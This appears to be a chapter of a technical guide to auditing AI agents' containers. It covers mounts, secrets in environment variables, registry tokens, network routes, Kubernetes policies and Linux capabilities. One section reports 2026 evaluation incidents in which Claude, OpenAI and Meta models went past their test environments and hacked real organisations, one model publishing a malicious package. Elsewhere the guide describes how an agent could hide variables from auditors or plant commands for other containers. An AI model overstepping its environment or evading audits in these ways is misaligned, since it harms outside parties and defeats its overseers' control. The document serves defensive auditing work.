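Docker can also accept commands over the network, so a container can send them without a mounted socket. Docker warns that a firewall blocking other machines from this endpoint may still leave it open to containers on the same host. The baseline entry "Control socket: absent" therefore has to cover network addresses as well as files.

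A filtering proxy on the socket restricts access less than it appears to. A tool that reads containers' labels (short descriptive tags) must be able to request their records, and amf3 notes that the same reply contains their environment variables. The operator should assume that an agent with access to such a proxy can read the environment variables of every container whose record the proxy will return.

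### What the mount list omits

Even a complete and correct list of mounts leaves out much of what the agent can read and change, because it includes the directory `/workspace` but not the files in it. A repository there may have an `.env` file with passwords, or a Git configuration with a token in the remote URL. The operator has to search the directory from the host to find these credentials.

The list also omits files that a process already has open. If an administrator unmounts a directory while the agent has a file in it open, the directory's line can disappear from `mountinfo` while the agent continues to read the file. A process can also inherit an open file from the program that started it. `ls -l /proc/48213/fd` shows the open files of the container's first process without opening any of them. Sockets appear only as numbers, which the operator can match to programs on the host with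 `ss`.

The contents of a mounted directory can change without any change to the mount. For example, a deployment tool on the host might copy a configuration file with a database password into `/srv/shared` every night, and an afternoon audit might find only harmless files because someone had just cleaned up the directory. Tools such as `lsof` can list the programs that have files open there, but only at the moment of the check, so the operator also needs to look at scheduled jobs and ask the people who use the directory. If field 9 of the `mountinfo` line is a network filesystem such as `nfs`, programs on other machines may be writing there too.

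### Two views of the environment

Environment variables are named text values that a program receives when it starts, and people often use them to supply passwords and tokens. `Config.Env` in the engine record contains the variables from the image and from the command that created the container. `/proc/PID/environ` contains those that the program with that process ID received.

The Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026) describes `/proc/pid/environ` as containing the environment from when the current program started. If the program adds a variable later, the file does not show it. A token that the program removes from its environment after reading it may still be in the file, readable by anyone with permission.

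The agent's commands can reveal what the loop's own file leaves out. A new process inherits a copy of its parent's environment, according to the Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*. If the loop has added a variable since it started and passes it on, the variable appears in the `environ` file of the next command. The result depends on where the variable came from:

| Source of the variable | In `Config.Env` | In the loop's `environ` | In the `environ` of the agent's commands |
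| - | - | - | - |
| Image, or options when creating the container | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Start-up script that then starts the loop | No | Yes | Usually |
| The loop, while it is running | No | No | If the loop passes it on |
| `docker exec --env` | No | No | No, only in that session |

The last row is easy to overlook. If a colleague opens a debugging session with a personal access token, the token won't appear in `Config.Env` or the loop's `environ`. The operator will find it only by reading `environ` for every process in the container while the session is still open.

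Some differences are normal. Docker's own example container has `HOSTNAME` and `HOME` in its environment although nobody set them.

`environ` is less trustworthy than most of `/proc` because its contents come from the process's own memory. A process can overwrite that memory or, according to the manual, use a system call to make the file refer to a different part of it. An agent could therefore hide a variable from the auditor in the processes it controls. The file is still good evidence of a careless operator's mistakes, which are more common than deliberate hiding.

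### Auditing secrets without copying them

An audit that saves every environment variable creates a new collection of secrets, often less protected than the originals. The operator can avoid this by processing the values on the host and writing only the results to the log.

A list of variable names is enough to compare with the baseline. The operator should report every name that isn't in the baseline, not just those containing `TOKEN` or `PASSWORD`, because `DATABASE_URL` may also include a password. Even variables without secrets can help an attacker. In one of the IBM tests, Eykholt and colleagues found variables that named internal services, which an intruder could have used to find the next target.

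To print only the names of environment variables, a program has to split the entries at the null bytes before it cuts each one at the equals sign. A typical command instead replaces the null bytes with line breaks and keeps the part of each line before the equals sign. A private key often spans many lines, most without an equals sign, and the command would print those lines in full.

Names alone do not show whether two containers have the same token. For that, the log can include a keyed hash of each value. A hash function turns a value into a short code from which nobody can calculate the value. With an ordinary hash, however, anyone who has the log can hash a list of likely passwords and look for matches. A keyed hash also depends on a secret key, so these guesses are useless without the key. This short Python program prints each variable's name, the length of its value and the first 16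 digits of a keyed hash:

```
import hmac, sys
key = open('/root/audit.key', 'rb').read()
data = open(f'/proc/{sys.argv[1]}/environ', 'rb').read()
for entry in data.split(b'\0'):
    name, equals, value = entry.partition(b'=')
    if equals:
        code = hmac.new(key, value, 'sha256').hexdigest()[:16]
        print(name, len(value), code)
```

For the example's first process, the output includes these lines:

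```
b'PATH' 60 5d0c1f7a93be2246
b'MODEL_PROXY_URL' 23 81e6b02c4fd97a35
b'REGISTRY_TOKEN' 40 c41f09d2e87ab365
```

`REGISTRY_TOKEN` is not in `Config.Env`. The image's start-up script reads it from a file in `/srv/shared` and then starts the loop. When the operator runs the program for `agent-40` and `agent-41`, it prints the same code for this variable both times, so all three containers have the same token.

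Because the mount is writable, any of the agents can also edit the file, and the other containers will use the altered version when they next start. If the script runs the file as shell code, which is a common way to load variables, an agent could add commands for the other containers to run.

Several details of the program matter:

- It hashes only the value, so the same token under two different names gives the same code.
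- It must use the same key for every container, or the codes will not be comparable. The key has to be long and random, and only root should be able to read it.
- It reads the key and the values from files. If they were arguments on a command line, other users on the host could see them in the process list.
- It prints names in Python's `b'...'` form, which makes control characters harmless. The agent can choose the names of its own variables and might otherwise disrupt the auditor's terminal.

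Each code has 16 hexadecimal digits, or 64 bits, so the chance that any two of *n* different values share a code is about *n*²/2⁶⁵, or 3 in 100 trillion for 1,000 values. A match can therefore be taken to mean that the values are the same, though a match on a value such as `true` doesn't matter. Including each value's length helps to distinguish a real token from an empty placeholder, but the operator may want to omit it for short passwords because it makes them easier to guess.

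The same method works for files that contain a single token. The operator should remove any trailing line break before hashing, or the hash will differ from that of the same token in a variable. Secrets also appear in command-line arguments, which are in `/proc/PID/cmdline` and often in the engine record. The snapshot procedure saves the complete record, so it should remove or hash these values before writing anything to disk.

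### Credentials outside the environment

Programs often keep credentials in files. Docker's secrets feature puts them under `/run/secrets`, and tools for Git, package registries and cloud services each have a usual place for them in the home directory. Mounted secret files appear in `mountinfo`, but files that came with the image do not, because they are part of the container's root filesystem. The operator can check the image separately from the running agent.

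By default, Kubernetes mounts a token in each pod for the pod's service account, the identity its programs use to contact the cluster. An operator can turn this off with `automountServiceAccountToken: false`. The usual location is `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount`, and the pod object shows both the mount and the account's name. The token identifies the account and usually contains an expiry time, but it does not list the account's permissions. Those are in the cluster's access rules, which an administrator can change without touching the pod.

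The operator can ask the cluster about them. For an account `runner` in the namespace `agents` (a Kubernetes namespace is a named section of a cluster and has nothing to do with the kernel's), the command is:

```
$ kubectl auth can-i --list --namespace agents \
    --as system:serviceaccount:agents:runner
```

Whoever runs it needs permission to act on behalf of that account, and the answer covers only one namespace. Permission to create pods deserves particular attention because an agent might use it to start a pod with fewer restrictions than its own.

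Cloud metadata services can supply credentials that are in no file or environment variable. A virtual machine in a large cloud can usually request temporary credentials for its assigned role or account from a fixed address, often 169.254.169.254, and a container on the machine may be able to do the same. On AWS, the operator can require a session token for these requests and limit how many network hops the reply may travel, which often keeps it from reaching a container. An auditor needs to check the machine's role in the cloud's console and whether the container's network allows the connection. The planned network rules that Maiti describes allow security audit agents to contact Google Cloud's metadata endpoint, so an inventory of such an agent's credentials should include those of its machine.

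### What a token allows

The audit of `agent-42` has established that the container holds a package-registry token and shares it with other containers, but not what the token permits. A token is often a random string, and the issuer keeps the record of its permissions. A variable name such as `READONLY_TOKEN` doesn't prove that the token is read-only, because someone may have since widened its permissions or pasted in a different token.

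The operator therefore has to ask the issuer, here the registry's administrator. Useful questions are which account the token belongs to, whether it can publish or delete packages as well as download them, which packages it covers, when it expires and when someone last used it. Many services show this on an administration page, where the operator can identify the token by its creation date or last few characters. Some also have an endpoint that accepts a token and returns its permissions.

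Trying the token out is a poor substitute. A successful download shows that the token permits downloads but doesn't show whether it permits publishing. Trying to publish could change the registry and would add misleading entries to logs the operator may later need for an investigation.

Suppose the registry's administrator replies that this token can publish packages and never expires. An agent that used it could then change software that other people's machines install. The example's baseline allows traffic only to the model-API proxy. If that rule is in force, the agent cannot use the token directly from this container. However, the agent might write the token into the repository, which the operator collects when the job ends, or another agent with the same token might have wider network access.

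A shared token also makes an incident harder to investigate and to stop. The registry records every action under the same account, so its logs may not show which agent was responsible. Revoking the token interrupts all the jobs, which gives the operator a reason to delay. Giving each job its own short-lived, download-only token would avoid both problems.

The operator should have the registry revoke the token, then recreate the containers without the variable or the mount. Deleting the variable from the start-up script is not enough, because running programs keep their copies and anyone who has already copied the token can still use it.

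### An audit of nine agent machines

Maiti reports one of the few credential audits of agents in ordinary use. A healthcare technology company ran nine agents built with the open-source framework OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine in Google Cloud. On 11 March 2026, another OpenClaw agent, Tony, connected to all nine machines over SSH and searched their shell start-up files, command histories, configuration files and workspaces for secrets. It also compared file permissions and security settings across the machines.

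There were four high-severity findings on three machines. One machine had 12 credentials in its `.bashrc`, a file of commands that runs when a shell starts, including a GitHub access token and keys for the cloud service that supplied the model. Every user on that machine could also read the configuration file where OpenClaw stored its credentials. A second machine had the same permission error, and a third had a model-service key in its `.bashrc`. Six machines had no findings above low severity. The company fixed all four high-severity problems that day but left open the medium-severity ones, which concerned `.env` files scattered through two machines' workspaces.

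The fixes were to delete the lines from `.bashrc`, keeping backups, and to restrict the configuration files to their owner. Maiti doesn't report that anyone replaced the exposed keys or asked the issuers what the keys allowed. Unless the company replaced them, anyone who had copied a key earlier could still use it. The backups may also contain the deleted keys, and programs that were already running would have kept them in their environment. Tighter file permissions protect against other users on the machine, but not against an agent that runs as the files' owner.

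The evidence has other limits. The audit covered virtual machines, so it involved no container mounts or engine record. Maiti is a security executive writing about his own company's agents, and no outsider checked the result. The paper also describes a 90-day deployment, although its first machine image dates from 3 February, 36 days before the audit. Its numbers are weak evidence of how common such mistakes are elsewhere, but they show that several can accumulate on one machine within weeks.

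Using an agent as the auditor creates new risks. Tony could log in to every machine and change files, which made it the most valuable target in the fleet. An agent that searches files for keys may also read the keys into its model's context, and from there they can end up in transcripts. Maiti suggests using ordinary scanning programs instead, or requiring separate authorisation for finding problems and for fixing them.

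Maiti proposes a long-term remedy similar to the example's model-API proxy. A second container next to each agent would hold the keys for all the agent's services and limit the destinations, rate and size of its requests. The abstract describes this as part of a deployed system, but a later section calls it a migration target. An agent under an attacker's control can still send requests through such a proxy, so the operator has to check what each key allows, just as if the agent held the key itself.

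## Network attachment

The registry token in `agent-42` is far more dangerous if the agent can contact the registry. According to the baseline it can't, because the container belongs to a single internal network on which the model-API proxy is the only destination. To check this, the operator has to distinguish the networks on which the container has an interface (attachment), the outgoing traffic that the rules along the route allow (permitted egress), and the connections that have succeeded (observed connectivity). Attachment doesn't determine permitted egress, because a firewall can block all traffic from a container on an open network, and a proxy can forward any traffic from a container on a sealed one.

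### Networks in the engine record

`HostConfig.NetworkMode` contains the network that someone requested when creating the container:

| Value | Meaning | What to check next |
| - | - | - |
| `bridge` or `default` | Docker's built-in network, with outside access by default | Firewall rules |
| Name of a network | A network that someone created | That network's own record |
| `host` | The container uses the host's network directly | Everything the host can contact, including its local-only services |
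| `none` | No interface except loopback, which leads back to the container itself | Sockets and shared files that could carry data out |
| `container:ID` | The container shares another container's interfaces | The other container's record |

In the example, the field contains the expected name:

```
$ docker inspect --format '{{.HostConfig.NetworkMode}}' agent-42
agent-net
```

An audit that checked only this field would pass the container. However, an administrator can attach a running container to another network with Docker's `docker network connect` command, which leaves `NetworkMode` as it was. The full list is under `NetworkSettings.Networks`:

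```
$ docker inspect --format \
    '{{range $name, $n := .NetworkSettings.Networks}}{{println $name $n.IPAddress}}{{end}}' \
    agent-42
agent-net 172.30.0.5
build-net 172.31.0.9
```

An hour after the job started, a colleague attached the container to `build-net` so that a test suite could download packages. Restarting the container will not undo this, because Docker reconnects it to all its configured networks whenever it starts. Someone has to disconnect it from `build-net` or recreate the container.

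The container's record does not show whether a network is internal. That setting is in the network's own record:

```
$ docker network inspect --format '{{.Name}} {{.Driver}} {{.Internal}}' \
    agent-net build-net
agent-net bridge true
build-net bridge false
```

Docker gives containers on an internal network no route to the outside and blocks traffic to and from other networks, but it does not separate those containers from each other. Docker's *Networking overview* states that containers on the same bridge network (the usual kind on a single host) can connect to all of each other's ports. The operator should therefore also read the `Containers` list in the network's record. For `agent-net`, it contains `agent-42` and `model-proxy`. If `agent-40` were also listed, the two agents could communicate directly, contrary to the baseline.

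An internal network usually includes the host. Docker normally gives the host an address on each bridge network, here 172.30.0.1 on `agent-net`. If a database on the host accepts connections on all the host's addresses, an agent on the internal network may be able to connect to it.

### Interfaces and routes in the kernel

The operator can confirm the attachment from the kernel state, starting with the network namespace. The first line here is for the host's process 1 and the second for the container's first process:

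```
$ sudo readlink /proc/1/ns/net /proc/48213/ns/net
net:[4026531840]
net:[4026532801]
```

The container's network namespace number differs from the host's, so the two have separate interfaces and routes. If the number matched another container's, both containers would share the same interfaces, and attaching either to a new network would connect both.

With `nsenter`, the operator can run the host's `ip` program in the container's network namespace. These two commands send no traffic:

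```
$ sudo nsenter --target 48213 --net ip -4 -brief address
lo               UNKNOWN        127.0.0.1/8
eth0@if61        UP             172.30.0.5/16
eth1@if74        UP             172.31.0.9/16
$ sudo nsenter --target 48213 --net ip route
default via 172.31.0.1 dev eth1
172.30.0.0/16 dev eth0 proto kernel scope link src 172.30.0.5
172.31.0.0/16 dev eth1 proto kernel scope link src 172.31.0.9
```

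The kernel sends each packet by the most specific route that matches its destination. Traffic for the proxy at 172.30.0.2 leaves through `eth0`. Traffic for a public address matches only the default route, so it leaves through `eth1` and `build-net`. Before the colleague attached `build-net`, there was no default route, and the kernel would have rejected a connection to a public address immediately.

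When a container is attached to several ordinary networks, Docker chooses which one supplies the default route, and the choice may change whenever someone attaches or detaches a network. An operator can control the choice with the `gw-priority` option, since Docker uses the network with the highest value. The container's routing table shows which network Docker has chosen.

`ip route` lists only IPv4 routes. The operator also needs `ip -6 route`, because a container without an IPv4 route to the internet may still have an IPv6 one. `ip rule` shows whether the kernel consults other routing tables first. An operator who does not want to start a program in the namespace can read the IPv4 routes from `/proc/48213/net/route`, though in a less readable form. On most processors the address 172.31.0.1 appears there as `01001FAC`, its four bytes in hexadecimal and in reverse order.

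### Name servers and published ports

A name server translates names such as `example.com` into addresses. Even without any other connection, a lookup can carry data out, because the requested name may travel to a server that the domain's owner runs. The container's name-server settings are in `/etc/resolv.conf`, and for an ordinary Docker container the engine record contains the path of that file on the host:

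```
$ sudo cat "$(docker inspect --format '{{.ResolvConfPath}}' agent-42)"
nameserver 127.0.0.11
[...]
```

On an operator-created network, this address belongs to Docker's own name server, which resolves container names and forwards other lookups to the host's configured servers. Recent versions of Docker don't forward lookups for a container attached only to internal networks, so by attaching `build-net`, the colleague probably enabled outside lookups as well as outside connections. On the default bridge, the container instead receives a copy of the host's DNS settings. In either case, the file only sets the default name server, and a program can query any other that the container's routes and the firewall allow.

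Published ports let traffic into the container. The command `docker port agent-42` lists the current ones, and `HostConfig.PortBindings` contains the requested ones. A port with the host address `0.0.0.0` accepts connections on all the host's IPv4 addresses, though a firewall further out may block them. If the host port in a `PortBindings` entry is empty, Docker chooses one. `NetworkSettings.Ports` can also include ports that the image declares but nobody has published, as in `"8080/tcp": null`. Other containers on the same network can still connect to such a port.

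Whoever connects to a published port can give the agent input, and the agent can send data back in the reply. Neither requires the agent to open an outgoing connection, so an auditor who is looking only for outgoing connections can easily dismiss the port. In the example, `docker port` lists no published ports.

### Filters outside the container

The route through `build-net` does not prove that traffic can reach the internet, since something may block it on the way. The nearest place to look is the host's firewall. Docker writes rules of its own and, when it uses the `iptables` firewall, lets operators add theirs to a list called `DOCKER-USER`, which the kernel consults before Docker's rules. In the example that list exists but is empty:

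```
$ sudo iptables -S DOCKER-USER
-N DOCKER-USER
```

An empty `DOCKER-USER` list does not prove that the host blocks nothing, because other programs may have added rules elsewhere. The operator should therefore save the full output of `iptables-save`, `ip6tables-save` and `nft list ruleset`. Rules in `DOCKER-USER` apply to traffic that the host forwards. Traffic from the container to the host itself goes through the `INPUT` list instead, so an operator who blocks all forwarding may still leave the host's own services open to the agent.

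The container's network namespace can have firewall rules too. Some operators use a start-up script that sets them and then starts the agent. The rules don't appear in the engine record or the host's own rule set, but the operator can list them by running `nft list ruleset` through `nsenter`. A process in the container that holds CAP_NET_ADMIN can remove them, so they restrict the agent only while it lacks that capability.

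Beyond the host, a cloud provider may filter traffic with rules attached to the virtual machine or its network. These rules appear in the provider's console, not in the output of `docker inspect`. By default, Docker replaces the container's source address with the host's when traffic leaves (masquerading), so traffic from `agent-42` is indistinguishable at the cloud firewall from that of any other container on the machine. In the example, the firewall permits outgoing HTTPS to every address because the host needs it for updates, and the same rule applies to the agent's traffic.

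A proxy is the hardest of these filters to judge from outside. `model-proxy` has one interface on `agent-net` and another on a network with internet access. The two records show that it could forward traffic between the networks, but its configuration file determines which requests it forwards. The operator has to read that file and confirm that the running proxy has loaded it.

Operators often direct programs to a proxy with environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. Many download tools use these variables, but the kernel does not enforce them. A program can ignore the variable, or the agent can clear it for a single command, and the traffic will then leave by whatever route exists. The same applies to `MODEL_PROXY_URL` in the example, which is set to `http://model-proxy:8080`. If the container were attached only to `agent-net`, an agent that ignored the variable would have no other route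 out. Because `build-net` is also attached, the agent can connect directly to any HTTPS server. A proxy variable is therefore evidence of how traffic was supposed to leave, but the operator still has to find the rule that blocks every other route.

### Testing a connection

Rules can be long and spread over several systems, so it is worth testing the result. The safest place is a second container with the same networks, because a test inside `agent-42` would add a process or a connection that the agent could notice. The destination should be a server that the operator runs, so that its log can confirm that the request arrived:

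```
$ docker run --rm --network agent-net --network build-net \
    curlimages/curl --noproxy '*' --max-time 5 \
    --silent --show-error --output /dev/null \
    --write-out '%{http_code}\n' https://probe.example.org/
200
```

The `--noproxy '*'` option makes `curl` ignore proxy variables. Without it, the request might go through a proxy and not test the direct route. The option matters even if the operator sets no proxy variables, because Docker's client can add them to new containers from its own settings.

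The reply shows that a container attached to these two networks can reach that server over HTTPS. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that `agent-42` can too, since a firewall rule might treat one container's address differently. The test container also had its own address on `agent-net`, so the agent could have detected it during the few seconds it was running. If that matters, the operator can run the test before the job begins.

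A failed test would have proved much less. It would show that this path, to this destination, failed at this time, and the kind of failure suggests different explanations:

- If `curl` cannot resolve the name, the lookup failed. A connection to a numeric address might still succeed.
- A refused connection means that something sent a refusal, perhaps the server and perhaps a firewall.
- A timeout may mean that a firewall discards the packets, or that the server is switched off.
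- A certificate error usually means that a server or an intercepting proxy answered, so some connection did succeed.

Running the same test from a machine with known internet access rules out the possibility that the server is down. Testing other ports, IPv6 and several destinations covers more paths, but no number of failed tests can establish that every path is closed, because each test covers only one. To support that conclusion, the operator needs the routes and filter rules, and can use the tests to check whether they work as written.

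The operator can also run `ss -tn` through `nsenter` to list the TCP connections now open in the container's namespace. Here there is only one, to `model-proxy`, so the agent isn't using the outside route now. It may have used it earlier, and the registry's log is a better place to check that than the container.

The finding on the registry token is now worse because the agent holds a token that can publish packages and has a working HTTPS route to the registry. After saving the evidence, the operator can close the route with `docker network disconnect build-net agent-42`, which takes effect while the container runs. The tests that needed packages will fail again, so whoever attached the network should get another source for them, such as a package mirror on the internal network. The operator would have to add the mirror to the baseline as a new permitted destination and audit it like the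 model proxy.

### Network policies in Kubernetes

In Kubernetes, the usual way to restrict a pod's traffic is a NetworkPolicy, an object that selects pods by their labels and lists the connections they may make or accept. A policy matching the example's baseline would look like this:

```
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-egress
  namespace: agents
spec:
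  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      role: agent
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
  egress:
  - to:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          role: model-proxy
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8080
```

Kubernetes stores this object, but the cluster's network plugin, the software that connects pods to each other, enforces it. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* states that creating a policy has no effect without a plugin that supports policies. According to minikube's *Network Policy*, a default installation of minikube, a tool for running a small cluster on one computer, doesn't support them. An operator who develops an agent on minikube could apply the policy above, see it in every listing and still have an agent with unrestricted egress.

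Even with a suitable plugin, several details can leave the agent with more access than the policy suggests:

- Pods may make any outgoing connection until some policy selects them for egress. If someone changes the pod's `role` label, the policy above stops applying to it.
- If the author omits `policyTypes`, Kubernetes counts the policy as an egress policy only if it contains egress rules. An author who tries to block all egress by listing no rules therefore blocks none of it.
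- Policies add up. A pod may make every connection that any of its policies allows, so one permissive policy cancels the effect of a strict one.
- In a rule, a namespace selector and a pod selector in the same list item mean pods with that label in that namespace. As two list items, they mean every pod in the namespace as well as every pod with that label in the policy's own namespace. The difference in the file is a single hyphen.
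- Traffic between a pod and the machine it runs on is always allowed.
- Most plugins ignore policies for pods that use the machine's own network (`hostNetwork: true`).

Once a plugin has processed a policy, it must isolate new pods before they start. A pod created earlier may run unprotected for a while, and the Kubernetes API does not show when the plugin has finished. If an operator tightens a policy during a job, whether existing connections stay open depends on the plugin, so an agent could keep using a connection that the current policy forbids.

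To audit a pod, the operator can read its labels and `hostNetwork` setting, list all policies in its namespace with `kubectl get networkpolicy --namespace agents -o yaml`, and work out which ones select the pod. `kubectl describe` shows how Kubernetes interpreted each rule. The operator still has to identify the network plugin and test it with two temporary pods, one with the agent's labels and one that no policy selects. If only the second can contact an outside server, the plugin is probably enforcing the policy. If neither can, something else may be blocking the traffic, and the policy could have no effect.

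### The open route in Anthropic's evaluations

A misunderstanding in 2026 between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that built the environments for some of its evaluations, led to unintended egress. In these evaluations, Claude had to break into the machines of a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but internet access was available. Like a proxy variable, the statement in the prompt did not restrict the network. Neither company knew about the access until late July.

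In the first three incidents Anthropic discovered, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. One organisation happened to share its name with the fictional target, another installed a malicious package the model had published, and the third was among about 9,000 targets a model had scanned. The route out of the test environment was already open, so the models did not have to defeat any barrier, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, writes that they "broke out". OpenAI's models, by contrast, had left their test environment in July through an unknown flaw in a package proxy.

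OpenAI's disclosure of that escape on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its security evaluations the same day and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. The incidents involved six of these runs, four of them against the same organisation. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected anything themselves.

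Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) reports that the search, done by an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

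Anthropic had to reconstruct from transcripts which runs had been online. A transcript contains only what a model did and saw, so an open route that the model never used may not appear in it. If someone had saved the routes and network settings at the start of each run, Anthropic could have selected the affected runs directly.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had attributed the attacks mainly to the models' belief that everything they encountered was simulated. In September it concluded that the models had also reasoned with a bias towards that belief and acted recklessly. It still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

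Irregular and its customers describe the fault differently. After a Meta model also broke into an outside service, a Meta spokesperson called the fault "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls the internet access unintentional and traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Irregular also writes that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. The misunderstanding may have arisen because one company saw the connection as a fault and the other saw it as part of the design.

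The same issue affected four AI developers. OpenAI disclosed its case in August, and *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) distinguishes that case from the earlier escape through the package proxy. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). Google had also disclosed a case by 19 September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told all four companies in late July.

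Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Someone who read a sample of transcripts would probably have missed them all. But the open route existed from the first step of every run in an affected environment, so checking the network was far more likely to find the fault than checking the models' behaviour.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration alone, and it now wants that configuration verified before every evaluation. Anthropic also says that careful validation of all internet access paths before the evaluations would have helped, as would real-time monitoring and closer review of transcripts or network logs.

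Neither company's account includes the network settings, so what an outside check would have found can only be inferred. Anthropic writes that the container in one evaluation had direct internet access. If it was an ordinary container, its routing table would probably have shown a default route, and a connection test from an equivalent container would have succeeded. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes internet access on the machines that Claude accessed as part of the exercise. If the agent's own container had no outside route in those cases, an audit of that container alone would have found no problem, and only a check of the machines it could contact would have revealed the internet access.

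Someone would also have had to recognise the test result as a fault. An engineer at Irregular who believed the exercise needed the internet might have seen a successful connection and moved on. Anthropic's staff could not have done that, because their own prompt ruled out internet access, so both companies needed to see the result before the first run.

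## User identity, capabilities and other privileges

The agent in `agent-42` can use the shared directory, the registry token and the extra network as an ordinary user. With more privileges, it could do more with each of them and might be able to change the host. Five rows of the baseline limit its privileges: user 1000, no capabilities, no-new-privileges, Docker's default seccomp filter and an enforcing AppArmor profile. The engine record has a setting for each, but the kernel applies privileges to each process separately, so the operator has to check every process.

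### Different privileges in one container

A process normally inherits its parent's privileges, so the agent's commands start with the same privileges as the agent's loop. A process started with `docker exec` does not descend from the loop and can have more privileges than it, even while the container's `Privileged` field remains `false`.

Suppose a colleague opened a shell in the example container with `docker exec --user root --privileged`. The shell's entry in `/proc` would include these lines:

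```
Uid:	0	0	0	0
CapEff:	000001ffffffffff
```

The shell runs as root with every capability that a recent kernel has, while the agent runs as user 1000 with none. If the colleague used the shell to run the project's tests, code that the agent wrote would run as root with all those capabilities.

While an exec session lasts, Docker's API returns its user, its `privileged` setting and its process ID on the host. The operator can request these from `/exec/ID/json` for each entry in `ExecIDs`. Docker does not restart the session when the container restarts, so an audit the next day may find no sign of it. Tenable's *CIS Docker 1.12.0 v1.0.0 L2.audit* contains a rule against privileged exec sessions, with a note that the scanner does not check it.

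This loop prints the relevant lines for every thread of every process in the container:

```
$ for pid in $(sort -u /sys/fs/cgroup/system.slice/docker-3f9c[...].scope/cgroup.procs)
  do
    grep -H -E '^(Uid|Gid|Groups|Cap|NoNewPrivs|Seccomp)' /proc/$pid/task/*/status
  done
```

A shorter way to list capabilities is `pscap`, which Datadog Security Labs' *Container security fundamentals part 3* uses on a web server in a container. However, `pscap` is meant to find processes that hold capabilities, and would probably omit the processes in the example, whose problem is in a capability set they do not currently use.

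### User, group and capability fields

For the container's first process, the loop prints the following, here without the file names. The other two processes have the same values.

```
Uid:	1000	1000	1000	1000
Gid:	1000	1000	1000	1000
Groups:	1000
CapInh:	0000000000000000
CapPrm:	0000000000000000
CapEff:	0000000000000000
CapBnd:	00000000a80425fb
CapAmb:	0000000000000000
NoNewPrivs:	1
Seccomp:	2
Seccomp_filters:	1
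```

The Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_status(5)* gives the order of the four user IDs as real, effective, saved set and filesystem. The kernel uses the effective ID for most permission checks and the filesystem ID for access to files. The process can also switch back to the saved ID. A process with the values `1000 1000 0 1000` can therefore become root again, even though it is running as user 1000. All four numbers should match the baseline.

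The group IDs follow the same order. If an operator specifies only a user number and the image has no account with that number, Docker uses group 0, root's group. `Groups` lists additional groups, which can come from the image or the `--group-add` option. Permission checks on mounted files use group numbers, not names. Group 6, for example, is `disk` on Debian, and its members can usually read the host's disks directly if the device files are available.

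The next five lines are sets of capabilities:

| Field | Set | Meaning |
| - | - | - |
| `CapInh` | Inheritable | Capabilities that survive the start of a new program, but take effect only if the program's file also lists them |
| `CapPrm` | Permitted | Capabilities that the thread may switch on |
| `CapEff` | Effective | Capabilities that the kernel accepts in permission checks now |
| `CapBnd` | Bounding | A limit on what the thread can gain by starting a program |
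| `CapAmb` | Ambient | Capabilities that an ordinary program keeps when a thread starts it |

Many scripts read only `CapEff`, and for the example they would report that the container has no capabilities. `CapBnd` is not empty, though, and its contents matter when a process starts another program. At that moment the kernel calculates the new permitted set from the old sets and from any capabilities attached to the program's file:

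```
permitted = (inheritable AND file inheritable)
         OR (bounding AND file permitted)
         OR ambient
```

An ordinary program has no capabilities attached to its file, and the agent's inheritable and ambient sets are also empty, so the result is zero. The result is different for a set-user-ID-root program, which runs as root regardless of who starts it. Many images include one, such as `su`. If such a program has no attached capabilities, the rule simplifies, according to the Linux man-pages, to "inheritable OR bounding", which here gives `a80425fb`, everything in the bounding set.

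Setting the NoNewPrivs bit to 1 prevents this. The kernel then ignores the set-user-ID bit and the capabilities attached to files, so the agent cannot gain privileges by starting a program. A process cannot clear NoNewPrivs, and its children inherit it. The setting does not remove privileges a process already has, so a root process with `NoNewPrivs: 1` is still root.

A capability outside the bounding set is harder to recover. Red Hat points out that if the engine drops a capability before the container starts, processes inside cannot get it back, even by running a set-user-ID program. There is a small exception. A thread can gain a capability missing from its bounding set if the capability is in its inheritable set and the thread executes a file that lists it as inheritable. `CapInh` should therefore be zero as well.

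Older kernels omit some of these lines. `NoNewPrivs` appeared in Linux 4.10 and `Seccomp_filters` in 5.9. An audit script should report a missing line as unknown, because treating it as zero could mean missing a restriction that is in place or reporting a fault that doesn't exist.

### Decoding a mask by hand

Each set is a hexadecimal number in which every bit stands for one capability. Bit 0 is the rightmost, and each hexadecimal digit covers four bits. The last eight digits of the example's bounding set are `a80425fb`, here in order from the right:

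| Digit | Binary | Bits set | Capabilities |
| - | - | - | - |
| `b` | 1011 | 0, 1, 3 | CHOWN, DAC_OVERRIDE, FOWNER |
| `f` | 1111 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | FSETID, KILL, SETGID, SETUID |
| `5` | 0101 | 8, 10 | SETPCAP, NET_BIND_SERVICE |
| `2` | 0010 | 13 | NET_RAW |
| `4` | 0100 | 18 | SYS_CHROOT |
| `0` | 0000 | none | none |
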